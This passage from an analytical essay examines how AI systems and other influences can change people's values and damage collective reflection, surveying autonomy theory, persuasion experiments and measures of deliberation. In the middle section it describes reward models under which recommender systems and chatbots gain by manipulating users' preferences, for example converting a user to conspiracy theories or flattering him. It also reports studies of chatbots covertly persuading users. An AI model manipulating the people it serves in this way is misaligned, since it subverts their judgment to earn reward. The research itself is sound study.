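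I think some values therefore need protection in their own right, and the calculation about the town's yes-or-no question suggests which. We have reason to fix a value when we are more confident in it than in our future reflection and abandoning it would do irreversible harm. A ban on massacres easily meets both conditions. Despite his caution, Cotton-Barratt also expects that good reflective governance will need some foundational moral values at the start. He worries more about leaving one out than about including too many, since people who reflect well can discard the extras later.

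Protecting extra values only works if people can later discard them, and some protections have been written to prevent that. The United States Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and it also forbade any amendment to that clause before then. Many of its framers would have said they were protecting something important. Germany's constitution of 1949 used the same device to put human dignity beyond the reach of any amendment, so we can't tell from a protection's form whether it is a good one. The two protections differ in what they allow people to do to others. If Germany's rule turned out to be mistaken, people would have been spared treatment they could otherwise have suffered, while the American clause left tens of thousands of people in slavery whom no later amendment could compensate.

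## Which influences on values damage the capacity to reflect?

A sermon or a moving documentary can change as many minds as a secretly altered news feed, often by stirring feelings more than by giving reasons. We need a test based on how an influence works to tell which of these damage reflection.

An influence can change someone's values without giving her a fair chance to judge the change. It can also leave her less able to judge whatever comes next. A campaigner who wins a resident over with one faked photograph has treated her unfairly, but she can still think as well as before. A church might convert someone through honest argument and then make her promise never to read its critics. Her conversion was fair, but the promise makes it harder for her to discover whether it was a mistake.

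### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann distinguishes three ways values change and proposes a test of whether a change is legitimate. Her examples are three people who all end up loving jazz.

Daniel dozes through parts of a concert with a friend who adores the music, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, shows them one video after another about its joys, and a few weeks later they are obsessed with it.

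Ammann asks how far each person determined the change themselves, and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening. Daniel sought the music out and could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then wore down her ability to leave. Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but they didn't go looking for jazz either, and the company chose its software mainly to make money. If the videos became a compulsion, Finley would also have found it harder to step back and ask whether they wanted to spend their evenings this way.

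Ammann's two tests can give different answers. Someone with a drinking problem who asks a clinic to keep her in for a month freely chooses a change she can't halt halfway. A reader of Ammann's essay compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann finds this objection somewhat persuasive, but she is wary of settling it by appeal to an ideally informed version of the person, for reasons much like Carlsmith's. Children raise a different difficulty, because they don't choose the values their parents teach them, yet many can revise those values later. Ammann calls her account a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education.

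She also accepts that her test has a considerable drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world oppose war, because nobody would have had any part in their own conversion. She thinks that giving up legitimacy risks much worse outcomes than missing a few good changes. She also considers preventing a legitimate change a harm. For example, a music service that learned Daniel's tastes perfectly before the concert might never have played him anything that could change them.

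The documentary about bullfighting does fairly well by these tests. A resident chooses to watch it, can walk out, and can read a breeder's reply the next morning. It does worse if the school shows it to every pupil and allows no discussion. A sermon is harmless to reflection where people can skip church without penalty, and more worrying where they would lose their jobs for skipping it. So the same film or sermon can pass in one setting and fail in another, which makes it hard to draw up a list of forbidden kinds of influence.

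### Whose approval counts?

Everyone's values have outside causes, such as the friend who took Daniel to the concert, so self-determination can't mean freedom from influence. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have tried to say when a value is still a person's own.

Harry Frankfurt looked at whether people approve of their own desires. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) recounts Frankfurt's contrast between two drug addicts. Both crave the drug, but the unwilling addict wishes he didn't, while the willing addict is content to be an addict and identifies with his craving. In Frankfurt's terms, the unwilling addict has a *higher-order desire*, a desire about his desires, that conflicts with his craving. This distinction explains why a person can feel that some of her own desires are alien to her.

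It doesn't explain what is wrong with Elsa, though. Like Carlsmith's brainwashed cultist, she approves of her new desire, because the cult changed both the desire and her opinion of it. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, since the cult could have shaped that too. A thorough enough manipulator can defeat any test based only on a person's present attitudes.

John Christman therefore looks at a value's history. Roughly, he asks whether a person would reject her value if she learned how she came to have it and nothing distorted her thinking as she considered this. Elsa might well recoil if she learned about the drugs. A resident who learned that the company had rigged her feed might look for the posts it had buried.

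*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that this kind of knowledge does affect people. In its experiment, each participant discussed one of sixty British policy positions with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The researchers picked positions on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. A plain label made little difference to how much people changed their views, but a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions made the conversation less persuasive. However, participants were told beforehand, whereas Christman asks how people would react afterwards. Someone who has been warned may also discount a good argument merely because it came from a persuader, so lower persuasion doesn't prove better reflection.

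Christman's test has trouble with a more careful cult. Suppose the leaders teach Elsa that only the drugs could have opened her ears, so she thanks them when she learns how they changed her. Christman can reply that the cult has distorted her thinking, but then he needs an independent account of undistorted thinking, which is much of what we wanted the test to provide. A practical answer is to list conditions that don't mention jazz. Elsa should be sober and rested, have spent some weeks away from the group, and have talked to people who left it. If she still thanks the cult, she may be right to, or the damage may be too deep for the test to detect.

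Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, propose the more modest condition that a person must at least be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't ask whether the new values fit with her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. The writers tended to adopt its slant, both in their posts and when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30 percent when it didn't. Elsa knows that she has come to love jazz, so awareness is at best a necessary condition.

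Callard thinks that theories based on approval can't explain how anyone acquires a new value by her own efforts. People judge values by the values they already have. If a new value follows from the old ones, the person has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to her. Callard adapts this dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson.

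Callard's answer is *aspiration*. Daniel has only an inkling so far of what is good about jazz, and he tries to hear the music as a jazz lover would. Callard reverses the usual order of authority by giving it to the later self. The earlier self looks up to the later one and tries to find a way towards it, rather than designing it, and the later self supplies the standard for judging whether the attempt succeeded. Teachers and friends can help, but the aspirant has to do the work herself.

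This describes Daniel better than Frankfurt's or Christman's account does. But a newcomer to Elsa's cult may also sense that the older members have something she lacks, and work hard to acquire it. Because she can't yet apply the standard herself, she has to rely on someone else to tell her whether she is making progress, and a cult leader will readily do so. Aspiration also leaves out most of the ways a population's values change. Few residents of the town set out to care about bulls. Most drift towards it over years of dinners and newspaper letters, and much of that drift seems unobjectionable.

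In all three theories, the test of legitimacy is something inside the person (her approval, her reaction to her past or her striving), and a skilled manipulator can produce each of these. Her surroundings are harder to fake. An outsider can check whether Elsa can leave, whether she keeps friends outside the group and whether she can hear from former members. These facts don't settle every case, but her future ability to revise her values also depends on them.

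### Machines that can change what they are meant to satisfy

Engineers face a version of the same problem when they build a system to give people what they want and the system can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Standard models of a decision-making machine include a set of possible situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function that scores each step. The machine looks for the course of action with the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The machine's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function. The same action may then score high by the person's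 present reward function and low by the one she had last year, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score should count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out hating such material and scores it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system stops showing it to him, he returns to his original values. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0 and that the system runs for five days. Its total score then depends on which version of Bob does the scoring.

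| Which preferences give the scores | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences on each day | 0 | +300 |
| Bob's original preferences | 0 | −500 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | 0 | +500 |

If Bob's preferences on each day count, the system loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other four. The total becomes positive on the third day, so converting him is the best policy, although he would have hated the idea. If only his final preferences count, converting him produces a net gain even when the system runs for a single day, because the converted Bob approves in retrospect. As in Elsa's case, the approval that justifies the influence was produced by that influence.

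Scoring by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but only because he started as a sceptic. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, showing him the material every day would score +500. If he then began to have doubts, the system would be rewarded for drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not fix it, because if the system has kept him in his old views, he would probably repeat his old request.

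Holding people to their original preferences can also lead them into lives that don't suit them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system designed to satisfy his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry long after he had come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already resemble these cases. A recommender trained to collect clicks over time is scored by users' preferences at each moment. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to being scored by their final preferences, which may help explain why chatbots flatter. The resemblance is loose, but the incentive to influence people can arise without anyone intending harm. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with two possible sets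 of preferences, a system that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will influence a person whenever she would give higher average scores in the long run with changed preferences.

Giving a system a shorter planning period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes readers distrust the site next month, so a system that optimizes only for today's clicks will keep serving it.

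In another of their examples, Diana's AI trainer can nudge her to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudges then, but approves of them once they have made her energetic. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet most people want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would like it to nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the scores can give the answer they want in both cases. We also need to know how the influence works and what kind of change it produces.

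The researchers compare eight scoring rules, and each one either rewards some objectionable influence or does too little. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would like the outcome at least as much as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana. The company in the bullring town would have to please both the resident who loves the ring and the person she might become if she turned against it. The rule also works only if doing nothing is an option, but a news feed has to put its posts in some order, and even listing the newest first favours people who post often.

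Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people judge the changes themselves, so that Diana could welcome being nudged into energy and Bob could object to being lured into paranoia. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) develops this idea of governing how preferences change. It separates momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can shift as a person uses a system. Kanwal and Tran think designers should try to keep the development of a person's values coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation. The layers are useful because a music app changing what Finley feels like hearing tonight is much less serious than one changing what they live for. But a system that can reshape a person's commitments can also get the person to endorse them, so the endorsement requirement needs the same outside checks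 that Elsa's case called for.

### From one person to a whole town

Suppose everyone in the town uses the same video site as Finley. Each resident can close the app at any time, and the changes in their tastes are mild. After ten years, the flamenco club has shut for lack of customers and nobody under thirty has heard the music live. A resident who tires of jazz has no flamenco club to go to, even though no single step took away her freedom. People's ability to change their tastes depends partly on which alternatives others have kept available, so testing one person at a time can miss the damage.

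Less variety of opinion isn't always a loss. Hardly anyone defends slavery today, and few people would want to restore the older range. The capacity to reflect depends on whether people could still consider a challenge to their views and change their minds in response to new evidence.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies one way in which that might stop happening. Companies train language models on what people write, people consult the models, and the next models learn from people whom the earlier ones influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each person makes a new but imprecise measurement. The AI combines everyone's opinions and announces the result, and each person then adjusts her opinion towards it. But people treat the announcement as independent evidence when it partly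 repeats what they said themselves. They therefore count their own opinions twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂). A trust of 1 means taking another party's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.2 means counting only a fifth of it. With *N* participants including the AI, each unit of confidence that the AI announces comes back to it as (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is above 1, old confidence grows each time it returns to the AI, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate and soon count for almost nothing. The group becomes certain of whatever it happened to believe early on, and Qiu and colleagues prove that it will almost surely never reach the truth. If the product is below 1, old confidence fades and the group finds the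 right answer. For a hundred people and an AI, trust of 0.2 in both directions gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so old confidence quadruples each time, while trust of 0.05 gives 0.25, so it fades.

A hundred people thus need only a little more than 0.1 of trust in each direction to lock themselves in. This result depends on the AI adding people's confidence together. If it averaged their opinions instead, giving each person a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal people's trust in the AI, and they would get stuck only if they trusted it more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. They also name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. The error comes from people mistaking their own opinions, repeated by the AI, for new evidence, so people who knew where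 the AI got its views could avoid it.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which a language model played a hundred people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. The authority could see everyone's opinions and shared its summary with the simulated people, who then updated their views. On every topic, opinions converged towards one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the mechanism can operate on opinions expressed in words, but the simulated people were told to trust the authority and had no new experience to contradict it.

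Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

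Qiu and colleagues found that, over time, the value-related concepts in people's messages became less varied among users of GPT-4 and more varied among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Less varied messages may not mean less varied values, because people may just be using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks. The data also don't show whether anyone became harder to persuade.

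### What do experiments on persuasion show?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Nearly all the experiments measure how far opinions moved, and a large movement might come from manipulation or from reflection working as it should.

The largest effects come from open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first experiment, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about fourteen minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than a chat about something neutral did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions,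 shifted it by 8.3 points more, and the AI systems exceeded the debaters by another 4.6. Of the participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The researchers traced this advantage to the amount of information the AI delivered. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the AI had no secret psychological trick. But a participant who receives close to two thousand words of argument in a quarter of an hour can't check much of it, so arguments she could have checked with more time do less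 for her reflection.

It also matters whether a persuader's claims are true. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A person can weigh such claims sensibly and still reach a view she would drop if she knew which ones were false. Her ability to reason is intact, but she is reasoning from false information. The same persuasive skill can also help people give up false beliefs, so the danger comes from what the persuader is rewarded for.

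Secret persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

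So the influence that would most clearly fail Christman's test had the least effect. That counts against the idea of a chatbot covertly changing its users' politics, and the twenty-point swing in the bullring town would be far larger than any covert effect in this experiment. However, the experiment tested only one economic policy, and people who seldom raised the subject would have heard few of the arguments. A company that controls a feed doesn't have to wait for its users to raise a subject. A one-point shift could also decide a close vote, although it would hardly show that the voters had lost their ability to think.

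Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that the large persuasive effects seen in experiments have carried over outside them. A likely reason, offered by Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. In ordinary life people can close the window, which is the freedom to change course that Ammann's test requires. Most experiments reduce this freedom by assigning people to the conversation.

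Two other studies come closer to measuring reflection. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing beliefs. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI could increase it. Less confident people may be more open to the other side or simply more confused, and a confidence score would look the same in either case. Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that persuasive messages could moderate people's opinions but had weaker and less consistent effects on how fairly they were willing to treat political opponents, which suggests that people can move towards the other side's position without becoming more willing to listen to it.

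### Help that people come to depend on

People can also lose the ability to reflect when nobody is trying to change their minds. Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that people who rely on AI for decisions can lose skill and confidence. In one study, students wrote better comments on each other's work with an AI's help. When researchers removed the AI, the students did significantly worse, and their comments became shorter and more generic. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it.

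A biased AI can also keep influencing people after they stop using it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made errors that matched its bias and kept making more errors than other participants when they later worked alone. The people who trusted the AI most made the most errors.

Dependence is an awkward case for Ammann's tests. The users chose the help each time and could in principle stop whenever they liked, but each use may have made stopping a little harder. Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss of skill. A programmer who forgets how to write certain code by hand may still achieve more of what she wants with an assistant. They worry more about changes in values, because a person can notice that she has lost a skill and practise it again, but if her values shift without her noticing, she will use the new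 values to judge whether anything is wrong.

They propose giving people work of their own instead of asking them to check a machine's answers. In a trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read the scans separately, and patients went for further tests if either saw a problem. The screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practising. A chatbot built on the same principle might ask a resident what she thinks about the bullring, and why, before offering any arguments. It is still a guess whether that would keep her moral judgment in practice, since these studies tested people on scans and students' essays, where the experimenters had some way of telling good work from bad.

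## Can a society's capacity for reflection be measured?

Nobody can check a town's verdict on bullfighting the way doctors can check a radiologist's reading of a scan against a biopsy. Researchers studying reflection therefore measure things that ought to go along with reflecting well, such as individual skills, the quality of discussions, and the freedom and variety of a society's institutions. A society could do well on any of these measures while reasoning badly.

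### Tests of individuals

Psychologists often measure *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, by asking people to rate the accuracy of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have found false. Discernment is distinct from believing more or fewer claims overall. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so their mistakes leaned towards doubt. However, the participants had been asked to judge accuracy, and someone who can spot a false headline in a test may not stop to do so when reading news on her phone.

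A training course can look better than it is if people become more doubtful in general. Suppose the bullring town runs a course on spotting fake news. Before the course, participants accept 70 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones. Afterwards they accept 55 percent of the true ones and 25 percent of the false ones. If the organisers count only the false headlines, they can say that the course cut belief in fake news by more than a third. But the participants also reject many true headlines that they would have accepted before.

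Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study radar operators, separates these two effects. In this model, every headline gives a reader some feeling of plausibility. True headlines feel more plausible on average than false ones, but the two kinds overlap, like two bell curves whose peaks are close together. The reader accepts a headline when the feeling is stronger than some threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Her *criterion*, written c, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting headlines, and a positive c towards rejecting them, whether they are true or false. This leaning is called *response bias*.

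If H is the share of true headlines she accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.70) is 0.524, because 70 percent of the curve lies below that point.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course (70% and 40%) | 0.524 | −0.253 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After the course (55% and 25%) | 0.126 | −0.674 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

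The participants' sensitivity, or ability to tell true headlines from false ones, barely changed, but as measured by the criterion, they went from slightly trusting to clearly suspicious. In a test where half the headlines are true, they get 65 percent right both before and after the course. Outside the classroom the change could do harm, because most news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, the participants would have judged about 70 of the 100 correctly before the course and only 56 after it.

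A simpler method is to subtract the percentage of false headlines accepted from the percentage of true ones accepted. This works here, since the gap is 30 points both times, but it can mislead. A very suspicious reader who accepts 14 percent of true headlines and 3 percent of false ones also has a d′ of about 0.80, but a gap of only 11 points. Real courses may have different results from the town's. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and found that inoculation improved discrimination without increasing response bias.

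*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third quantity, *myside bias*, which is the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views and reject those that don't. An overall criterion can hide this bias. For example, a bullfighting fan might have a criterion of −0.3 for claims that favor bullfighting and 0.3 for claims that count against it, so his average of 0 would make him look balanced. According to a Templeton Foundation summary of this research, people discern truth from falsehood quite well, and their political bias more often makes them doubt true claims than believe false ones.

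Even in a town full of discerning and unbiased readers, people could do a poor job of reflecting on their values. They might all know how long a bull takes to die in the ring but never ask whether that matters.

*Calibration* is a different skill: how well people's confidence matches their knowledge. If someone is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims she is 80 percent sure of are true. This skill should help people notice when they need to look something up or listen to an opponent. But someone who knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated on a quiz where half the statements are true, by answering "50 percent" every time. Measuring calibration also requires an answer key, so it can't be used to test how confident someone should be that bullfighting is wrong.

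Questionnaires on *actively open-minded thinking* come closer to the subject of values. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as that one should look for evidence against one's own opinions. One weakness is that people report their ideals, and it is much easier to agree that one should listen to critics than to do it. The wording can also put some groups at a disadvantage. In 2019 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak reported that religious people had scored especially low on a scale the two researchers had helped to develop, partly because it included items about revising "beliefs", a word that made religious people think of their faith.

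The *cognitive reflection test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures reflection by what people do. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. To get this right, a person has to doubt her first answer long enough to check it. Psychologists often use this test to measure analytical thinking. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes an analysis of 31 American studies in which people with stronger analytical thinking told true news from false more accurately.

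The same analysis found that analytical people were more inclined to accept news that suited their own politics. Someone who is good at checking arguments can use that skill mainly on her opponents' arguments, and a population of such people could score highly while the two sides grew more certain. The questions have also become famous, so a high score may only show that someone has seen the answers.

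Literacy is more basic, since someone who can't follow a newspaper article can't weigh its argument. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies for its Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024. On average, 26 percent scored at or below the lowest of its main literacy levels. At that level, people can manage short texts and simple lists but struggle with anything longer. This suggests that a large minority would find it hard to take part in a written debate. Over the previous decade, average literacy rose significantly only in Finland and Denmark. But literacy doesn't protect a society from terrible ideas, since nearly all German adults could read when the Nazis took power in 1933. The analysis of American studies also found that education had no significant effect on how well people told true news from false.

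In *Individual Differences in Resistance to Truth Decay*, written for RAND, an American research institute, Matthews, Parker and colleagues (2022) tried something similar to combining such tests into one score per person. In 2019 they asked 1,333 Americans about scientific findings, recent news events and conspiracy theories. They also tested whether participants could tell factual statements from opinions, and asked how far they trusted experts and whether they thought there was an objective truth to be found. People who were good with numbers and scientific reasoning generally did better. So did people with higher incomes, white people and those who had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016.

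Those differences could come from how people reason or from what the researchers chose to reward. They counted trust in experts as a good sign, so someone who trusts experts blindly gains points, while someone who has caught them in errors may lose some. Matthews and colleagues looked at which answers went together and found three patterns. The first combined acceptance of scientific findings with trust in experts. In the second, people rejected conspiracy theories and could tell fact from opinion fairly well, but distrusted experts; they leaned Republican or independent. The third mostly reflected partisan positions. On a single score, the careful sceptics in the second group would have looked like a weaker version of the first. The researchers had also expected people with unjustified confidence in their own knowledge to resist experts' advice, but these people were more willing to accept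 it.

### Measures of discussion

People who reason well alone can still reason badly together, as the students with the urn did, so some researchers study conversations. The best-known tool is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, using a debate in the British House of Commons as their example. They took their standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle disputes by exchanging arguments as equals. Coders score what they can observe in a transcript. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists the five things they look for: whether people can participate, how fully speakers justify their positions, what kind of reasons they give, whether they show respect, and whether they make constructive proposals.

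Detailed instructions help different coders reach the same score, but they don't establish which scores are good. Bächtiger and Lindell observe in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that researchers had not agreed on a threshold for high or low quality, and propose using an exemplary discussion as a benchmark. The choice of standards is also open to dispute. Political theorists such as Iris Marion Young have argued that people can contribute to a discussion through stories and rhetoric as well as formal argument. A resident who describes her grandfather's life as a breeder may teach others at the meeting a great deal and still get a low mark for justification.

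A more serious problem is that speakers can be courteous and give reasons for everything without considering what anyone else says. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, to find out whether discussion changes how people reason. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates some 20 to 40 statements of values and beliefs that might bear on the issue, and then ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for how similarly they rated the statements and another for how similarly they ranked the policies. A correlation of 1 means that the pair put everything in the same order, and −1 means that they put everything in the opposite order.

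If two people see an issue in much the same way, they should want similar policies. If they see it differently, their preferred policies should differ to about the same degree. Writing *r* for a pair's agreement on considerations, *q* for its agreement on policies and *m* for the number of pairs, the index is

DRI = 1 − (2/*m*) × the sum of |*r* − *q*| over all pairs

The score is 1 if the two kinds of agreement match exactly for every pair, and 0 if they differ by 0.5 on average. Suppose three residents of the town, Ana, Ben and Carla, rank five policies that run from a full ban to a subsidy for the ring. For simplicity, suppose their discussion changes their rankings but not their ratings of the statements.

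| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies, before | Agreement on policies, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Before the discussion, the mismatches are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.7, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. Ana and Ben care about the same things but back different policies, perhaps because each has picked up a slogan from a different campaign. Afterwards, every mismatch is 0.1 and the DRI is 0.8. Ana and Carla now disagree more about policy, which helps raise the score because their different reasons now lead to different conclusions. The index therefore doesn't reward consensus as such, and researchers can calculate it without deciding which policy is right.

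Niemeyer and colleagues found a real case much like this in Queensland, Australia, where twelve citizens considered what to do about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. The citizens agreed on many of the considerations at the start, but their policy preferences didn't reflect that agreement, and the group scored −0.07. The researchers blame misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers for the mismatch. After deliberating, the group scored 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and the typical gain was about 0.11. Groups improved most when they began with activities that built trust, especially if the participants worked out their own principles for the discussion. Starting this way helped most on complicated topics.

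But a group can get a high DRI without reflecting. A congregation whose members all recited the same reasons and the same conclusions would score 1. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that such conformity would raise the index but doubt that it explains their results, because participants filled in the surveys privately and even those who still disagreed became more consistent. That is a good defence of these forums, but it couldn't be relied on in a country with a powerful censor. In another of their cases, some committed climate sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the remaining group's score improved. A town could raise its score in the same way by making dissenters unwelcome.

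People who answer at random can score well too. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated groups of people who answered at random. The version of the index in these simulations correlates each statement with each policy across people and compares the results from two halves of a group. Random answers make both correlations small, so they look consistent. Groups of 30 scored 0.39 on average, and groups of 100 scored 0.68, which is higher than the Queensland citizens scored after real discussion. The pair-by-pair version has a milder form of the same problem. With 30 statements, random answers would score roughly 0.1 if people ranked five policies, but about 0.4 if they ranked ten.

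Veri's correction gives less weight to a mismatch when both correlations are weak, so pure noise scores close to zero. It lowers the random groups' scores to 0.13 and −0.09. Scores from real forums change much less. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a forum's score rose from 0.22 to 0.54 on the standard index and from 0.22 to 0.52 on the corrected one. The choice of statements remains a weakness. Researchers usually take them from interviews and media coverage, and Flechtner warned in 2025 that the lack of a standard procedure makes results hard to compare. If nobody includes a statement about the bulls' suffering, the town can get an excellent score without considering it.

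In a later experiment, *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found that groups can score well on one of the two discussion measures while barely improving on the other. Groups of five AI systems, built on leading language models from late 2025, discussed twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. On an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, the AI groups averaged 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 of a human forum. But their DRI rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the human assemblies. They also started with about a third as much variety of opinion as the humans. The transcripts were polite and full of reasons, so someone who read only those would have thought the groups reasoned together about as well as people do, but the systems mostly elaborated a position they already shared. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave them personas based on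 real citizens' answers. This made their starting views more varied than the humans', but the DRI still didn't improve.

These tools suit a meeting or a parliament, but a whole country has no single conversation to assess. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, instead asks experts to rate countries. *Deliberative component index*, a data page from the QoG institute at the same university, lists the five things they rate: how far political leaders give reasons for their policies, how far they appeal to the common good, how far they respect counterarguments, how widely they consult other elites, and how widely the public joins in. A statistical model combines the ratings into one score for each country and year. In QoG's dataset, the scores run from 1946 to 2024.

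This makes it possible to follow a country for decades, which nobody can do with citizens' assemblies. But four of the five ingredients describe leaders, so a country could score well because its ministers give thoughtful speeches, even if most citizens never hear them. The definition also contrasts reasoning about the common good with emotional appeals and group loyalties, so it relies on the standard that Young disputed. Experts can also misjudge a country, and those who admire its leaders may overrate the leaders' reasons.

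### Freedom, correction and independence

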